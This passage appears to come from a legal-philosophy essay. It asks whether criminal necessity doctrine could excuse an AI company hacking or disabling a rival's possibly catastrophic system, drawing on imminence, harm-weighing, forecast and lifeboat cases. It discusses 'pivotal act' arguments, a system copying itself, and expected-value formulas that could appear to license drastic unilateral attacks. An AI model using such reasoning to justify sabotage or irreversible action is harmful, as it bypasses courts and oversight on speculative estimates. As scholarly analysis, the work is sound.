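It is less clear that A should accept punishment. Compensation makes up for a loss, but punishment condemns the person who caused it, and if A acted rightly there is nothing to condemn. The best-known argument for punishment in such cases concerns politicians. In his 1973 essay on "dirty hands," the political philosopher Michael Walzer imagines a leader who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden around a city. Walzer thinks the leader may have done the right thing and still be guilty of a moral crime, and that he should ideally suffer some penalty for it.

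One could reject Walzer's conclusion and still think A should turn itself in. If A's directors hide what they did, nobody can check whether the danger was real or decide who deserves compensation. They should at least hand over their evidence and stand trial. They could fulfill this duty to answer for their actions while pleading not guilty.

### Why a court might convict someone who acted rightly

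Even if act 3 was morally right, it does not follow that the law should provide a defense. Fletcher's *Law and Morality* contrasts legal positivists, who think that a valid law can be immoral, with critics who sometimes treat moral acceptability as a condition of being law. A positivist can accept that A might act rightly and still have no legal defense. But positivism does not settle whether lawmakers *should* leave such a gap.

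The main argument for a gap between what is morally justified and what the law should allow is that a legal defense is available to everybody, including people who misjudge their situation. Torture is a common example. Someone might believe that torture would be right in a hypothetical case where a prisoner certainly knows the location of a bomb, and still want the law to prohibit torture without exception. Interrogators would probably think they faced such a case much more often than they did.

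The same could happen with AI developers. Suppose ten companies each sincerely believe that a competitor is about to cause a catastrophe, and only one is right. A defense for reasonable mistakes might protect several of the nine attacks on harmless systems. If the legislature limits the defense to companies that turn out to be right, all ten will still expect to qualify. Refusing the defense entirely might discourage the companies with the most doubts, but probably not one that is certain everyone is about to die, for the reason Kant gave about the man on the plank. So the law could refuse the defense without preventing the one attack that was needed, but it also would not stop a company that was certain and wrong.

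There are good arguments against leaving a gap. A criminal conviction is a way of blaming someone, so it seems unjust to convict A for doing the right thing. It seems worse if Frowe is correct that A had a duty to do it. Punishing A to discourage other companies would also use A as a means, which many philosophers who defend strong rights would oppose.

Defenders of the gap can reply that prosecutors may decline to bring charges, judges may give light sentences, and a president or governor may grant a pardon. But A has no right to any of these, and a well-connected company would be more likely to receive them. It would be fairer to write a narrow defense that sets out what a defendant must show, as lawmakers have done for ordinary emergencies.

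These arguments are decisive in favor of giving the hiker a defense. Anyone can see a blizzard, and if she misjudges it, the owner loses a door and some firewood that she can pay for. Punishing hikers like her would do more harm than the occasional unnecessary break-in. Act 3 is different because A's evidence is technical and much of it may be secret, and a mistake could cost an innocent company $10 billion. The law could reasonably give the hiker a defense and refuse A one for Act 3, even if both acted rightly. Act 1 is closer to the hiker's case in one respect, because publishing B's safety evidence lets others check whether A was right to worry.

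People who would deny A a defense often rely on the possibility of a pardon once the facts are known. After act 3, the facts might never be known, because A could have destroyed the only system investigators could test.

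## Imminence: how close the harm must be

The hiker breaks the cabin's lock while snow is already falling. Suppose instead that the sky is clear, but a week-long blizzard is due tomorrow and tonight's rescue flight is the last before it arrives, so she breaks in to use the only radio for miles. Whether the danger to her is imminent depends on which of three tests a court applies.

The near-harm test requires the harm to be about to happen. The hiker fails it because nothing will hurt her tonight. Under the last-chance test, the harm can be further off if the opportunity to prevent it is about to pass. She meets this test because nobody can rescue her after tonight. Under the certain-harm test, even a distant harm counts as imminent if it is sure to come. Whether she meets this test depends on how reliable the weather forecast is.

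### The kidnapper's captive

*Defending Imminence* (Kimberly Ferzan, 2004) discusses an example from the law professor Paul Robinson in which the near-harm and last-chance tests give different answers. A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. The kidnapper brings food every morning, and the captive could kill him during one of those visits and escape. Under the near-harm test, the captive has to wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife, when it will probably be too late. Robinson thinks the captive may act as early as he needs to in order to defend himself effectively.

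It is harder to say which morning is the captive's last chance. Read strictly, the last-chance test makes him wait until the morning of the day he is due to die. Robinson thinks the Model Penal Code's self-defense section may also require him to wait that long, because force must be "immediately necessary," and he considers this requirement too strict. Waiting gives the kidnapper time to change his mind, which could save both lives, but the kidnapper might instead decide to kill the captive a day early.

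The Code's necessity section does not require imminence, so a defendant's timing matters there only as evidence of whether he believed he had to act. *Necessity and coercion in Scots criminal law* (Barclay 2022) similarly proposes that Scotland replace its current requirement that the threat be immediate with a requirement that the response be reasonable.

### The demonstrators at Vermont Yankee

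In October 1977, demonstrators blocked the main gate of Vermont Yankee, a nuclear power plant in Vernon, Vermont. The plant had been shut down for six to eight weeks for repairs and refueling, and the demonstrators wanted to stop workers from restarting it. Police arrested those who refused to leave, and prosecutors charged them with trespass. The defendants pleaded necessity and offered to call experts on the dangers of the plant. The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony and refused to instruct the jury on the defense.

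In *State v. Warshow* (1979), the Supreme Court of Vermont upheld the convictions. Chief Justice Barney, writing for the majority, defined an imminent danger as one that is, or reasonably appears to be, "threatening to occur immediately, near at hand, and impending." He considered low-level radiation and nuclear waste long-range hazards, which people have time to address without breaking the law. A reactor accident could happen suddenly, but Barney understood the defendants to claim only that they were preventing the "chance" or "possibility" of one. He limited the defense to harm that is "reasonably certain to occur," and rejected the defendants' argument that an accident could be so serious that the mere possibility should be enough.

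Barney's first reason is about time, and it explains well why the law should care how distant a harm is, but the second is about probability. A meltdown could be very unlikely and still be seconds away, so calling an improbable accident "not imminent" is confusing. A court that thinks a risk is too small to justify a crime could say so directly when it weighs the harms.

Justice Billings dissented because he thought the same offer of evidence described an imminent danger on the day of the arrests. Besides complaining about nuclear power in general, the defendants had offered to prove that this plant's cooling system had defects, which they believed could and would cause a meltdown within seven seconds of a failure at start-up. They also said they had exhausted every other way of stopping the start-up. Billings would have let them present their evidence, even though they might well have failed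 to prove enough for the defense to reach the jury.

Billings has the better argument about procedure, because the majority dismissed the danger as speculative without hearing the experts who were supposed to show otherwise. The seven seconds also matter to the last-chance test, because operators can ordinarily shut down a reactor they have started. Blocking the gate was the last chance to prevent an accident only if the accident would happen too fast for anyone to stop it.

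Justice Hill agreed that the convictions should stand, but he accused the majority of putting "the cart before the horse." He thought a court should decide whether the defense is available before it considers imminence, and that legislative preclusion made the defense unavailable here. Congress and the Vermont legislature had approved nuclear power and set up a system to regulate it, which implied that they thought its benefits outweighed its dangers. A jury that acquitted the demonstrators would be deciding that question again. Hill relied on *State v. Dorsey* (1978), a New Hampshire case about the Seabrook nuclear plant, which held that opponents could keep lobbying for a change in the law and that their failure so far "does not make a case of necessity."

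Billings replied that the defendants wanted to prove an emergency that the regulators had failed to prevent, and that no legislature had chosen to let a meltdown happen. He added that one of the statutes Hill cited told a state panel to make people aware of the potential liabilities of a nuclear plant, which hardly shows that lawmakers had declared nuclear power safe. Hill answered that the regulatory system existed to deal with the danger the defendants described, and that officials do not fail merely by declining to close a plant over a speculative risk. On his view, waiting until an hour before the start-up would not have helped the defendants' case much.

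### The sleeping husband

Judges have argued most about the imminence requirement in cases where a battered woman kills her abuser. Judy Norman's husband had beaten her for many years, burned her with cigarettes, forced her into prostitution and often threatened to kill her. When she left, he found her and brought her home. In June 1985, she told sheriff's deputies that he had been beating her all day. They said they needed a warrant to arrest him, and she said he would kill her if she had him arrested. Within the hour she overdosed on pills, and her husband told the paramedics to let her die. The next day, when she talked of having him committed for treatment, he said he would cut her throat before anyone got to him. That evening, she got a pistol from her mother's house and shot him in the head while he slept.

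A jury convicted Norman of voluntary manslaughter for killing her abusive husband while he slept, and the judge sentenced her to six years in prison. An appeals court ordered a new trial so that a jury could consider self-defense, but the Supreme Court of North Carolina reversed that decision in *State v. Norman* (1989). The majority defined an imminent threat as one that "must be instantly met" and that nobody can guard against by calling for help. Because her husband was asleep, the majority thought Norman had "ample time and opportunity" to find another way to stop the abuse. A psychologist had testified that she believed her death was inevitable, but the majority answered that believing a harm is inevitable at some indefinite time does not make it imminent. It feared that a looser rule would let people kill when it was convenient, based on predictions about what the victim would have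 done later.

Justice Martin argued in dissent that the meaning of "imminent" depends on more than measurable time. Norman had sought help from the police and social services, but neither had protected her. If she reasonably believed that she could not escape and that the next beating might kill her, Martin thought a jury could find the threat imminent even while her husband slept. In *State v. Grant* (1996), the same court refused to overrule the Norman decision.

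Maryland's highest court was more generous in *Porter v. State*. An abused wife who hires a contract killer can argue imperfect self-defense, which reduces murder to manslaughter (*Clear and Present Danger*, Maryland Appellate Blog, 2017). *While Dangers Gather*, an article on battered women and preemptive war, criticizes courts that ignore what led up to the killing.

The North Carolina majority's point about "ample time" is weak here, because Norman had spent two days trying the alternatives it had in mind. If she could not have defended herself once her husband woke up, she has a strong case under the last-chance test. The majority's worry about prediction is stronger, because it found no evidence that her husband had ever given her a nearly fatal injury. She was therefore asking the jury to infer that he was about to do something worse than anything he had done in twenty years.

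### Whether imminence is only evidence of necessity

Many criminal law scholars conclude from cases like Norman's that imminence matters only as evidence that the defendant had to act. If other evidence shows that she did, they would drop the requirement. Ferzan disagrees, and her best example is a man having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend carries a gun, draws it quickly and has a violent temper. The man reasonably believes that the wife will confess sooner or later, that the friend will then try to kill him, and that he will not be able to defend himself then. His only effective defense is to kill the friend now. The last-chance test seems to permit this, although the friend does not intend to hurt anyone.

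Ferzan concludes that self-defense must be a response to aggression. A person can have a bad temper, a powerful weapon or even a passing wish to kill somebody without having attacked anyone. On her account, the imminence requirement identifies when someone's conduct has become an attack. She applies the same reasoning to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, arguing that if a country may strike as soon as it needs to, it may strike an enemy that does not yet have the weapons it is expected to use.

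Ferzan replies that the kidnapper in Robinson's example is already attacking his captive by holding him prisoner, so the captive may use deadly force whether or not the kidnapper plans to kill him. The example therefore does not show that people may strike before an attack begins. Ferzan also treats Norman as a hostage and thinks Norman was right to use deadly force. If a woman really cannot leave her abuser, her captivity is an attack in progress, and a court does not need to predict when the next beating will come.

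This is a convincing account of self-defense, but A could accept all of it and plead necessity instead. The hiker may break the cabin owner's window even though he has not attacked her, so an argument that imminence identifies aggressors cannot explain why a necessity defense should require it. But A would then take on the burdens of a lesser-evil justification, including the duty to compensate. Ferzan would also set a very high standard for anyone who claims to be overriding rights now to reduce the total harm later.

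Two other arguments that Ferzan discusses do apply to the necessity defense. Fletcher argues that individuals may act on their own when a danger is so close that the police can no longer intervene and the legislature can no longer judge which interest should prevail. Joshua Dressler argues that people are less predictable than "funnel clouds" because they can change their minds, and that predictions of what someone will do well into the future are more likely to be wrong. Ferzan thinks both arguments are really about whether the act was necessary. She is probably right, but that does not help A, because every version of the defense requires A to show that its act was necessary.

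### Hungary and the Danube dams

A 1977 treaty required Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on its share in 1989 and later argued that it had done so out of ecological necessity. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, applied the rule that necessity could excuse a state for breaking an international obligation only if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril."

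The international court said that imminence means immediacy or proximity and "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility.'" But it added that a peril in the distant future might count as imminent if it is proved certain and inevitable. This is the certain-harm test. It conflicts less than it seems to with the North Carolina court's holding that "inevitable" does not mean "imminent," because Norman's psychologist described what Norman believed would happen to her, whereas the international court required evidence available at the time to establish the peril itself.

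Hungary could not provide that evidence. A committee of its own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that nobody could reliably forecast the ecological effects without at least five years of monitoring after construction. The court also found that Hungary could instead have discharged gravel into the river to replace what the current eroded, or treated the river water to supply Budapest, although treatment would have cost more.

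The rule governs dealings between states, so A could not rely on it in a criminal court. A might still cite it as an analogy, since the court accepted that a country need not always wait until a disaster is close. The analogy would be risky because the court relaxed the requirement that harm be close only for a peril that is certain. If Hungary could not prove what a dam would do to its groundwater, A would have great difficulty proving what an unreleased AI system will do to the world. The court also said that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions, and it would be strange to give a company that power.

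### A's thirty days

A plainly fails the near-harm test on the day it makes its forecast. It has thirty days to call a regulator or go to court, and Barney's reason for rejecting long-range hazards applies. A might pass on the night before the release, but only if the catastrophe would follow soon afterwards, not if B's system would need a year to do its damage.

A's best argument is that it may soon be too late to act. Until B releases it, the system runs on computers that A can disable. If copies then spread to thousands of other machines, nobody may be able to recall them, and waiting for the first signs of disaster would be like waiting for the kidnapper to pick up his knife. A also has a stronger case than the Vermont Yankee demonstrators, as the majority understood theirs, because A is concerned about a particular system with a release date. That is closer to the start-up defect that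 Billings wanted a jury to hear about.

The reply is that the more distant a harm is, the less certain it is. In thirty days, B's engineers might find the flaw, its directors might postpone the release, a regulator might step in, or A might discover a mistake in its own forecast. None of this can happen if A attacks on the first day. The last-chance test therefore requires A to wait until the window for acting has nearly closed, even if A saw much earlier that it would close. A may leave a reasonable margin in case the attack takes longer than expected.

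A could object that B may improve its security in the meantime. Ferzan's figures for an ordinary killing fit this problem well. Suppose that on the first day A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B's system is catastrophic, and an attack has a 70 percent chance of stopping it. By the last day, A is 70 percent sure of the danger, but an attack has only a 30 percent chance of working. The chance that A prevents a catastrophe is 21 percent either way. But the chance that A is attacking a harmless system is 70 percent on the first day and 30 percent on the last. With those figures, B has a strong claim that A should wait.

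A's last useful chance to publish B's safety evidence comes early in the thirty days, well before its last chance to break in, because people need time to read the evidence and get a court order before the release. That is a good reason to treat act 1 more leniently than act 3 if a court uses the last-chance test. For act 2, the deadline depends on how B's system relies on A's model. If B needs only one copy and already has it, A's last chance has passed because destroying the model would achieve nothing.

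Act 4 does badly under all three tests. Most of A's rivals have no dangerous system and no release date, so the harm from them is neither near nor certain. A could make a last-chance argument that it has to disable their clusters while it is still ahead, which is Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that the leading developer must act before others catch up. But the rivals would then be like the friend with the gun, whom nobody may kill merely because he might become dangerous later.

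It also depends on a forecast about overall AI progress. Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI systems will match people at most kinds of work, so a judge would have little basis for deciding that this year was A's last chance. A also plans to keep the clusters disabled indefinitely, which is a little like the hiker staying in the cabin permanently because there will be other storms.

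## Weighing harms when the catastrophe is only probable

The hiker can easily compare the harms. She will almost certainly freeze if she stays outside, and the owner will certainly lose a lock if she breaks in. A, however, has to compare a certain loss of $10 billion with a catastrophe that may never happen. If B's system has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, there is a 98 percent chance that A would be wrecking a harmless system.

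### Whose judgment counts

The legislature or the common law, not the defendant, generally decides which harm is worse, according to a criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. In the Alaska case *Nelson v. State* (1979), a man whose truck was stuck in a marsh took a dump truck from a highway department yard, failed to pull his own truck out, and damaged the dump truck. *§ 22.02 General Rules* reports that the court rejected his necessity defense, partly because strangers had offered to help. The court let Nelson rely on the facts as he reasonably saw them, but his judgment about which harm was worse had to be correct.

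A would probably win an argument about values, since a judge would rank human survival above $10 billion. The official commentary on Hawaii's statute assumes that every life has equal value, so that saving the greater number can justify a crime (whether anyone may trade lives in this way is a separate question). A's main difficulty is that people disagree about whether the danger exists. Massachusetts's highest court has limited the defense to generally recognized harms, excluding debatable ones such as the arms race, and a judge could consider AI catastrophe debatable too.

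Under the Model Penal Code, A needs only a sincere belief about the facts, but in California that belief must also be reasonable. People in the AI industry sincerely hold beliefs like A's. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent.

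The choice of standard also affects what evidence a court will hear. In *People v. Craig*, a New York trespass case, the trial judge thought that only the defendants' state of mind mattered, so he excluded their experts' testimony as irrelevant. On appeal, the defendants argued for an objective standard, which would have made that testimony relevant. A might also want an objective standard, although prosecutors would then call experts who reject the forecast.

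According to the Supreme Court of Missouri, a judge deciding whether to instruct the jury on necessity takes the defendant's testimony about the facts as true, then considers whether those facts are legally sufficient for the defense. If A's engineers testified that B's system had tried to copy itself in a test, the judge would have to accept that testimony for this purpose. It is less clear whether the judge would also have to accept their conclusion that the system has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone.

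That conclusion is a belief about facts. But the claim that a 2 percent chance of extinction is worse than a certain loss of $10 billion is a ranking of harms, so the court should decide it. Section 3.02 of the Code gives no method for doing so, because it doesn't mention how likely either harm is. Read literally, it would let A count the full harm of human extinction, however unlikely extinction is. But A also has to believe that its act is necessary to avoid that harm, and a company that is 98 percent sure the system is harmless does not quite believe this. The most sensible reading is that the harm A wants to avoid is a *risk* of extinction, which the court should weigh according to its probability.

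### How courts discount a harm

Judges openly weigh harms by their probability in negligence cases. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge with nobody aboard broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for failing to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. For example, an owner should spend $500 to remove a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000, because the expected loss is $1,000.

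Hand later applied the same idea to free speech. When leaders of the American Communist Party appealed their convictions for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, Hand considered whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justified restricting their speech. The Supreme Court adopted his test in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) and upheld the convictions. But a violent revolution is so grave that the test could justify suppressing speech with almost no chance of causing one. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court instead protected advocacy unless it is both intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A would be asking a criminal court to apply something like Hand's test to an even graver evil.

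Judges in necessity cases rarely multiply the size of a harm by its probability. The Vermont Yankee majority refused to do so and required the harm to be reasonably certain, a standard that is too strict. Suppose a tenant smells gas in an apartment building at night and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an explosion within minutes that would kill 200 people. She breaks down the boiler room door and shuts the valve. By her estimate, she damages a door to save an expected 20 lives, but she has no defense under the Vermont standard because the explosion was not reasonably certain.

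The German code handles the tenant's case better because it requires judges to consider the degree of danger. The western federal courts require a "direct causal relationship" between the crime and the harm averted, as Schwartz quotes the rule in the *University of Chicago Law Review*. This requirement concerns how much difference the act makes, not how likely the danger was to begin with. The tenant's act removes nearly all of the danger, while only opening a window might have removed very little of it.

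### The expected-harm test

A simple formula combines these considerations. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if A does nothing, *q* the chance if A acts, *H* the harm the catastrophe would do, and *C* the expected harm of the act itself. The act passes if

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

Suppose that act 3 would reduce the risk of killing 8 billion people from 2 percent to 1.9 percent. The reduction is one in 1,000, so A saves 8 million lives in expectation. US agencies value a life at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess safety regulations. At that value, B's $10 billion of property is worth fewer than 1,000 lives. If the attack would also kill 100 bystanders in expectation, *C* is still below 1,100 lives. The expected number of lives saved is thousands of times larger, so act 3 passes.

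The attack passes even if it barely reduces the risk. A reduction of one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and about one in seven million would be enough to pass.

Act 4 also passes. Suppose that disabling every rival's computing clusters would destroy $5 trillion of value and kill 100,000 people who depend on them, a combined harm equivalent to at most 600,000 lives. A reduction in risk of one in 1,000 would outweigh that harm about thirteen times over.

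The test is much harder to meet when the disaster is an ordinary one. If B's system could do at most $100 billion of damage, A would have to reduce the chance of that damage by more than 10 percentage points to justify destroying $10 billion of property, before counting any harm to bystanders.

Now suppose that B's government mistakes the intrusion for an attack by a hostile state, and that this adds a 0.2 percent chance of a war that kills everyone. The chance of catastrophe if A acts is then about 2.1 percent instead of 1.9. Compared with not acting, A has raised the risk by one in 1,000, so act 3 causes 8 million more deaths in expectation. If the war would kill only 1 billion people, the added risk of war would cause 2 million deaths in expectation, and act 3 would still save 6 million lives on balance. A therefore needs a fair idea of how likely its attack is to start a war and how bad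 that war would be.

When the harm to be avoided is extinction, the balancing test excludes almost no act that is sure to reduce the risk. A court that applied it would mostly be deciding whether *p* − *q* is positive, which is what A knows least well. A's engineers may have studied for years how systems like B's go wrong, but they know much less about how other people would react to an attack. B might restore the system from a backup and release it early with less testing. Other developers might start hiding their work, or a government might take over B and push its program harder. Act 4 could have any of these effects in many countries at once. Act 1 could backfire if a careless group learns from the published evidence how to build B's system, but regulators and outside experts can at least examine the evidence before anyone does something irreversible.

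A's lawyers could reply that the formula already allows for uncertainty about whether the attack would raise or lower the risk. If A's best estimate, after considering everything that could go wrong, is that the attack reduces the risk by one in 1,000, the expected saving is 8 million lives, even if the attack could easily make things worse. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that A's estimate is unbiased, and A made it while deciding whether to cripple a competitor. Suppose a judge starts by assuming that such private attacks raise the risk by one in 1,000 on average, and she trusts that assumption as much as A's analysis. Averaging the two gives zero, and the act fails because it still costs $10 billion. Her assumption would also be a guess, since nobody has a record of such attacks. But a small benefit that disappears when a judge makes a slightly different guess is a poor basis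 for an acquittal, especially in California, where the defendant has to prove the defense.

### Estimates of the danger

People in the field call their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe "P(doom)." The economics writer Tim Harford suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that people who find the question too complicated make up a number.

The most careful current figures come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, and a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr gives the overall forecasts.

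| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Estimates vary widely around the medians. In a December 2024 survey of researchers, reported in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the median chance given for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10 percent, but a quarter of respondents put it at 1 percent or less and a quarter at 25 percent or more. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. According to *Views on AI Existential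 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject gave an average of 50.5 percent before it began, compared with 16.2 percent for AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

Discussion does not seem to do much to resolve disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent, and neither persuaded the other.

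This dispute hardly matters to the balancing test. Suppose that act 3 removes a twentieth of the risk, as it does when it reduces 2 percent to 1.9. It then saves 80 million lives in expectation on the worried group's figure and 480,000 on the skeptics' figure. Either number is far larger than the harm that act 3 does. A would therefore gain little by proving the worried group right, and a prosecutor who called only skeptics could still lose on this point.

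However, A cannot simply use a survey figure as *p*. The forecasters considered all AI systems over years or decades, whereas A must estimate the danger from one system that B plans to release this month. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 may think any particular release is extremely unlikely to cause it. None of these surveys measured the chance of catastrophe after one developer attacks another, which A would need for *q*.

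Some critics would keep all estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe out of court. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these estimates, unlike most quantitative forecasts, do not come from a validated model or method. They point out that if two people announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, anybody would want to see the evidence. They also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes the related objection that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

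A could answer that nobody can avoid using some probability. A regulator who ignores every estimate is in effect treating the chance as zero, which is also a guess. This is a fair reply when somebody has to set a policy, but it is weaker in a criminal trial, because a court can find that A failed to show a serious danger without deciding that there was none. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about governments, which at least answer to voters, their argument applies more strongly to a company that wants to destroy its competitor's property.

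### Tiny chances of vast harms

When act 3 reduces the risk by one in a million, it passes only because extinction is so bad. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than any certain benefit, however large. *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes this view look absurd. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a magical reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will keep his promise, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. That offer is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky, whose argument for pivotal acts depends on very large stakes, had named the problem in a 2007 blog post.

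The simplest way to protect Pascal is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day, because he thought such a man would not worry about it. Ignoring small chances also makes sense because nobody can estimate them. If A claims that its attack reduces the risk by one in a million, no expert could show that the true figure is not one in a billion. In the formula, the first figure counts as saving 8,000 lives, which easily justifies act 3, and the second as saving eight, which does not.

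Any threshold below which risks are ignored can miss a larger risk spread across many acts. A company could run 100 experiments, each with a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, and ignore the risk of each, although together they carry a risk of about one in 1,000. It could add up the risks first, but then somebody has to decide which ones belong together, and different people would group them differently.

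Hayden Wilkinson gives a more general argument in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One version starts with an act that is certain to save one life. A 99 percent chance of saving a million lives seems better, and a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more people seems better again. Someone who accepts 2,000 such steps, each cutting the probability by 1 percent of its current value, ends up preferring about a two in a billion chance of an enormous benefit to saving one person for certain. To avoid this conclusion, she can reject a step, but then she has to hold that *no* number of additional lives would justify accepting a slightly lower probability at that point. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that the only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

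A's original argument is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because a 2 percent chance of extinction is not tiny and a reduction of one in 1,000 is ten times Buffon's threshold. The comparison fits better when A admits that its attack would reduce the risk by only one in a million. Even then, it would be odd to ignore the benefit completely. If 10,000 engineers could each make a different improvement that reduced a 2 percent risk by one in a million, together they would cut it in half, and it would be a mistake for all of them to do nothing because each contribution was so small.

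A court has an easier problem than these philosophers because it doesn't have to decide whether small chances matter morally. It can set a minimum probability for the necessity defense because small chances are hard to prove and easy to invent. The minimum should be low enough to protect the tenant who smells gas. It should probably apply to how much the act lowers the probability of harm. Otherwise any act against a serious danger would qualify, however ineffective, including act 2 if destroying A's own model had a one in a million chance of delaying B.

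Without a minimum probability, B could use the same reasoning to justify breaking into A's computers first. If A's intrusion has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen, the expected loss is 8,000 lives.

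## Harming and killing people who pose no threat

The formula that favors act 3 subtracts the 100 dead bystanders from the number of lives saved. Judges have rarely been willing to do this when the people killed had threatened nobody. The hiker's case does not raise this problem because she burns only furniture. It would arise if she reached a survival shelter with room for one, found a man already inside, and dragged him out into the snow.

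### The longboat and the yacht

In 1841 the *William Brown*, bound from Liverpool to Philadelphia, hit an iceberg and sank with thirty-one passengers who had no place in its two boats. The Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)* reports that the longboat was leaking and overloaded, and that about a day later, in heavy rain and rough water, the crew began throwing people overboard to lighten it. They killed sixteen passengers and no sailors. A ship rescued everyone else the next morning.

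Alexander Holmes, the only one of these sailors the authorities could find in Philadelphia, stood trial for manslaughter. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), Justice Henry Baldwin told the jury that necessity can sometimes justify killing. If only one of two people can survive and they owe each other nothing, either may save himself. But the danger must be "instant, overwhelming," and the killer must have no duty to put the other person's safety first. Sailors have that duty to passengers, so a sailor who was not needed to run the boat had no right to save himself at a passenger's expense.

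Baldwin also thought that people in equal positions should draw lots if they have time. Holmes's lawyers answered that nobody draws lots at midnight in a sinking boat, and that the crew had at least kept married couples together. After deliberating for about sixteen hours, the jury convicted Holmes and recommended mercy. Baldwin sentenced him to six months in prison and a $20 fine.

A is in a better position than Holmes because it owes B's neighbors nothing like a sailor's duty to passengers. The requirement of a fair selection is harder for A to meet. A has thirty days, so it cannot claim that there was no time to select fairly. The people it would endanger are whoever happens to depend on B's servers, and none of them are A's own staff.

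In the English case, four men from a wrecked yacht spent nearly three weeks in an open boat with almost no food. Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens then killed Richard Parker, the ship's boy, who was the weakest of them, and the three survivors ate him. According to the jury's findings, reprinted in *Dudley Stephens excerpts*, the men had no appreciable chance of living unless they killed someone, but there was "no greater necessity for killing the boy" than any of the others.

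In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the Queen's Bench Division held that killing Parker was murder. Lord Coleridge reasoned that when English writers allowed a private person to kill out of necessity, they meant self-defense against an attacker, and Parker had attacked nobody. Coleridge also denied that people have an absolute duty to preserve their own lives, since soldiers and ships' captains may have a duty to die. He asked what measure anyone could use to compare the value of lives, and pointed out that the person making the comparison would profit from it. The court sentenced the defendants to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

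Grove, one of the judges, made another argument, which reached Coleridge too late to include in the judgment. If no rescue had come, two of the three survivors could have killed the third on the same grounds, and the stronger of the last two could then have killed the weaker. Three people would have died to give the fourth a chance. Someone who counts lives can object to the last killing, which saves only one person by killing another, but not to the first two, which each save more people than they kill. A faces a similar series if Yudkowsky is right that other laboratories would soon take B's place. Each new attack could endanger new bystanders for a reason that looks sufficient at the time.

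### The farmhouse and the town

The Model Penal Code's drafters took nearly the opposite view. In their official commentary, they described a man who can save a whole town only by breaching a dike, knowing that the water will drown the people in a farmhouse. They argued that saving the larger number should justify the killing, because the law of homicide exists to protect life and he saves more lives than he takes. They added that most people would probably accept a net saving of lives if the choice of whom to sacrifice is not unfair.

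That condition would explain the result in *Dudley and Stephens* without a rule against ever killing innocent people. The men picked the boy because he could not resist, whereas the man at the dike did not pick the farmer, whose farmhouse was where the water had to go.

The drafters' example is persuasive, but it assumes that both the flood and the town's rescue are certain. Not every legislature that borrowed from the Code followed it this far, and Kentucky's defense excludes intentional homicide. Where the law does follow the Code, A could at least argue that bystanders' deaths do not automatically defeat the defense.

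### The conjoined twins

England's Court of Appeal, in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), allowed an operation that was certain to kill a child. Jodie and Mary, as the judges called them, were joined at the pelvis. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so Jodie's heart pumped blood for both. Without surgery, Jodie's heart would fail and both would die within months. If surgeons separated them, Jodie could expect a fairly normal life and Mary would die within minutes. The parents refused consent, and the hospital asked a court whether it could lawfully operate.

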